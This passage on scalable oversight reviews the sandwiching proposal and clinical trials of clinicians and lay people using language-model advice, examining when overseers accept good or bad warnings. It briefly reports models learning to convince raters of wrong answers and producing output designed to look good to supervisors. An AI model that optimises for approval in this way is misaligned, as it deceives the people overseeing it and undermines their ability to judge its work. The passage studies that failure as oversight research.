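A commenter on Cotra's post objected that people who can't reliably judge a result will get "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The commenter cited the fusion power generator as an example and expected any project that measured its success entirely by human approval to fail. Later experiments in which models learned to convince raters of wrong answers support this worry.

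Sandwiching meets part of the objection, because the experts' labels show when the non-experts have approved something bad. The experts have to stay out of the training completely, as Cotra agreed in reply, or the method may succeed only because of the expertise it is supposed to do without. But if the experts also overlook a hazard, the method will appear to have succeeded. There are also no experts to consult when a model knows more than everyone. Cotra expected methods that had worked in sandwiching experiments to have a good chance of working in that case too. This is a reasonable hope, but those experiments can't test it.

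Another comment compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have had this difficulty for centuries, but the commenter thought an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a much better contract.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports a first trial in which people discussed two sets of hard questions with an unreliable chatbot. One set tested specialist knowledge. The other was about long passages that people had too little time to read, which made ordinary readers temporary non-experts. People with the chatbot did substantially better than people without it, and also better than the chatbot alone. The researchers describe the method as working "imperfectly but surprisingly well".

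The participants, like the people who attempted GPQA, knew that each question had an answer to find. But an annotator who sees nothing wrong with a recipe may not start the conversation.

*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong generalization among the methods researchers have since tested in this way. But those experiments use a small model in place of the non-experts, so they don't show how people respond to a warning. Medical researchers have come closer by giving generalist physicians a model to consult and scoring the results against the judgement of specialists.

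### NOHARM's ratings of clinical actions

The specialists' judgements come from the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM*, which its researchers revised and extended in 2026. They started with questions that Stanford physicians had sent to specialists about real patients, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties. Eight language models then suggested good and bad actions a physician might take in each case, and the researchers condensed the suggestions into 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test.

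Three board-certified physicians from the panel of 29 independently rated each action, which gave 12,747 ratings. On the nine-point scale, a 9 meant leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant carrying it out could cause severe harm. Ratings near the middle meant the balance of benefit and harm was uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the most extreme rating.

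In the 95.5 per cent concordance among the physicians, three ratings count as agreement if they lie within two points of one another, such as a 7, an 8 and a 9. The figure covers the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, not the uncertain ones. If none of the eight models suggested an important test, it may be missing from the benchmark, and a system that failed to suggest it would lose no points.

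The best system could have caused severe harm in 2.9 per cent of cases and the worst in 24.6 per cent, mostly through omissions. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest error rates.

These percentages do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would be hurt. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told.

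One of the cases shows how hard it can be to tell good advice from bad. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue taking it. The researchers' example of a stronger answer to her physician was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Their example of a weaker answer was to go ahead cautiously, with a slower infusion, protective medicines beforehand and close monitoring. A lay reader might well prefer the weaker answer, because it includes precautions and follows the patient's wishes.

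### Generalist physicians with a model's help

The NOHARM researchers then recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked, including clinical AI products. The same grader scored all 606 plans against the specialists' ratings, with heavier penalties for more serious errors.

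The physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Some never used the AI they had access to. Those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan.

The researchers compared the chats with the plans and found that physicians had often left out sound recommendations from GPT-5.4. They calculated that if the physicians had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians' plans and the model's recommendations must therefore each have included useful points that the other lacked.

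The trial does not show why the physicians left the recommendations out. A physician may have doubted a recommendation, overlooked it in a long reply, or thought it too obvious to write down. The instructions asked for complete plans, but people who are paid to finish six cases or are short of time may not write as thoroughly as a model. If the physicians left out mostly routine advice, the result has little to do with mistrust.

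The calculation also doesn't mean that overseers should accept every recommendation. A physician who copies them all gets a higher score on this test because GPT-5.4 is usually right, but would also copy its mistakes. That physician contributes knowledge to the plan but no longer checks the model.

The researchers also tested three ways of using models to review answers: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised it, or one model combined several independent answers. These arrangements improved the result only when a strong model did the final review. When a weak model did it, adding models could make the answer worse. Review by a different model worked better than self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but the choice of final reviewer made more difference.

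Developers usually put a person in that final position. If people behave like models in this respect, a weak human reviewer could remove good advice that several strong models had agreed on. The experiment did not include human reviewers, but the physicians in the trial similarly left out sound recommendations from GPT-5.4.

### Warnings during real visits in Nairobi

The physicians in that trial wrote plans for invented versions of past cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi and Kiambu, has tested warnings during visits with real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Since February 2024 they have been able to use a tool called AI Consult, which sends a patient's notes to a language model and returns advice.

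In the first version of the system, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had done so. The physicians judged 7.8 per cent of the model's responses potentially harmful. Clinicians acted, at least in part, on 58 per cent of these responses, but on only 22 per cent of those that could have reduced a risk to the patient.

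A little arithmetic shows why this pattern is worrying. If an overseer accepts a share t of the good advice and a share f of the bad, then

ratio of good to bad advice accepted = ratio of good to bad advice offered × t/f.

An overseer who can't tell good advice from bad will accept equal shares of each, so t/f is 1 and the accepted advice has the same proportion of good to bad as the advice offered. In Nairobi, the clinicians accepted 22% of the good advice and 58% of the bad, so t/f was 0.38. If they had accepted advice at random, more of what they accepted would have been good.

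The figures may reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their decisions more than any attraction to bad advice. The researchers later audited the 37 responses that reviewers had flagged as major concerns. In most of them, the model had endorsed or failed to correct a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than proposing anything dangerous itself. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice meant changing a diagnosis or a prescription. The audit did not cover the 78 minor concerns, which may not follow this pattern.

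This explanation still matters for safety labels, because an annotator who is about to label a dangerous recipe safe has even less reason to look further if the model's output supports that label.

### Making clinicians look at warnings

Penda rebuilt the tool so that it checked every visit automatically. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could choose to read. For a serious concern, a red window appeared and stayed until the clinician acknowledged it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the new version in early 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups. The tool also ran invisibly for the group without it, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received.

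A panel of physicians who didn't know about the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 49 per cent of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with about 57 per cent without it.

At first, clinicians often ignored the red warnings. The researchers counted a visit as "left in red" if the last warning on any part of it was red. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits were left in red both among clinicians with the tool and among those without it, so showing people the warnings had made almost no difference. The reduction in treatment errors during this early period was only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians, and told each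 one how often they left visits in red compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20 per cent for clinicians with the tool and remained at 40 per cent for the others.

Ignoring a red warning was not always a mistake. The researchers compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings of that part:

| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
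|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Red warnings tended to indicate real problems with diagnosis and treatment, but for tests the colours had no clear relationship with the physicians' ratings. The green results are the most relevant to subtle hazards. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the cases the tool marked green, so a clinician who took the green tick as proof of safety would often have been wrong.

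The physicians' ratings were an uncertain standard, because when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). They also judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

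Patients' behaviour would have been a poor guide to quality. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (8 per cent) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12 per cent). The researchers suggest that patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A model trained on these patients' choices might learn to overprescribe, as the objection to Cotra's proposal predicts.

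### The later trial

A trial designed mainly to test whether patients benefit began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

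Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. They had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool.

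The trial also contains the best evidence on how clinicians treated the warnings, a review of 1,000 red warnings by a panel of six Kenyan family physicians. The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought that 72 per cent of these decisions were unjustified. Since the clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following at least some of it. Like the physicians who used GPT-5.4, these clinicians seem often to have followed only part of a sound recommendation.

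Penda had given the earlier group coaching and comparisons with colleagues, but the trial added no extra incentives for clinicians to follow the tool. This may help explain why they left so much advice unused. Clinicians in both groups may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool, which would make it look less useful than it was.

### Members of the public

Clinicians can at least examine the patient and draw on their training. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, studied 1,298 members of the public, who could do neither. They gave participants descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the others could use any source they liked.

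When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used other sources. The models alone were right about what to do next 56 per cent of the time, but the people using them were right less than 45 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to how people and models interacted.

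The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a current model may ask better questions. The participants also had to describe the problem themselves, while a model that helps an annotator can read the whole response. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't predict how well an assisted person will do from how well the model does alone. Unlike these participants, the physicians in the NOHARM trial gained from a model's help, possibly because physicians know what to tell a model and how to judge its reply. The two trials used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish whether expertise explains the difference.

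### What makes a warning usable

In the formula above, accepted warnings are more likely to be correct than the model's warnings overall only if the overseer accepts a larger share of the correct warnings than of the false ones. Suppose a model gives 100 warnings and 20 are correct. An overseer who can't check them and accepts half at random will accept about 10 correct warnings and 40 false ones, so one in five is still correct. If the overseer has some evidence that lets them accept 80 per cent of the correct warnings and only 10 per cent of the false ones, they will accept 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so two in three are correct.

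Whether people rely too much on a model's help depends on the form of that help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to check whether statements from AI systems were true, with various kinds of help from another model. People relied too much on the helper when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, but their trust better matched its accuracy when it showed only search results and the evidence it had found. The researchers also found that combining people's ratings with the model's, according to how confident the model was, worked better than using either alone.

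An explanation can make people less careful because it is also an argument for the verdict, and a reader who doesn't know the field can only judge whether it sounds convincing. Evidence gives the reader something to compare with the statement. The same may apply to hazards, although the experiment was about factual accuracy. An annotator who sees only "unsafe, 95 per cent confident" has to decide whether to trust the model, but if they were also shown the CDC's advice on refrigerating garlic oil, they could compare it with a recipe that leaves the jar beside the stove.

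A warning may therefore be most useful as a suggestion of what to look up. For the garlic recipe, an annotator could probably find the CDC's advice from the word "botulism" alone. Looking things up will not help if no public source describes the danger, or if understanding the source takes years of training.

A specific warning is also easier to check than a general one. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

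She didn't need to trust the model's opinion, because the warning included something she could check within a minute. A warning that the boy "may have a serious condition" would have been just as true but much harder to act on. One success that a clinician remembered doesn't show how often such warnings are right, but it shows how a person can use a correct one.

False alarms make people less willing to check. In early tests of the rebuilt tool, red warnings appeared whenever a clinician had left out part of a patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but clinicians could not realistically record them all. Korom and colleagues had noticed that clinicians begin to ignore warnings when too many appear, so they made the tool more lenient. Some false alarms in the first version came from a lack of local knowledge. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent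 as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude, and it read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Clinicians who received unsuitable advice said it reduced their confidence in the tool, which may have led them to ignore good advice later.

Timing also affected their response. Penda at first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable about taking it back. So Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished each section of the notes. The equivalent in labelling would be to show a warning before the annotator chooses a label. This would make it easier to change course, but annotators might adopt the model's view without forming their own.

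Checking takes time even when the warnings are good. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it, though the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Annotators under strict time limits may not have time to check warnings, and those paid by the task have a reason to dismiss every warning.

Overseers will still be unable to check some warnings, and will need someone to pass them to, as Njeri did. If each referral costs $8.33 for five minutes of a specialist's time, and only one warning in 16 is correct, as in the example with o1-preview's error rates, the developer pays about $133 for each hazard the specialist confirms. That is affordable for advice that could kill someone, but the referral has to go to the right specialist. An allergist would probably recognise the danger of a second infusion for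 the woman with melanoma, but might not be able to help with the garlic case.
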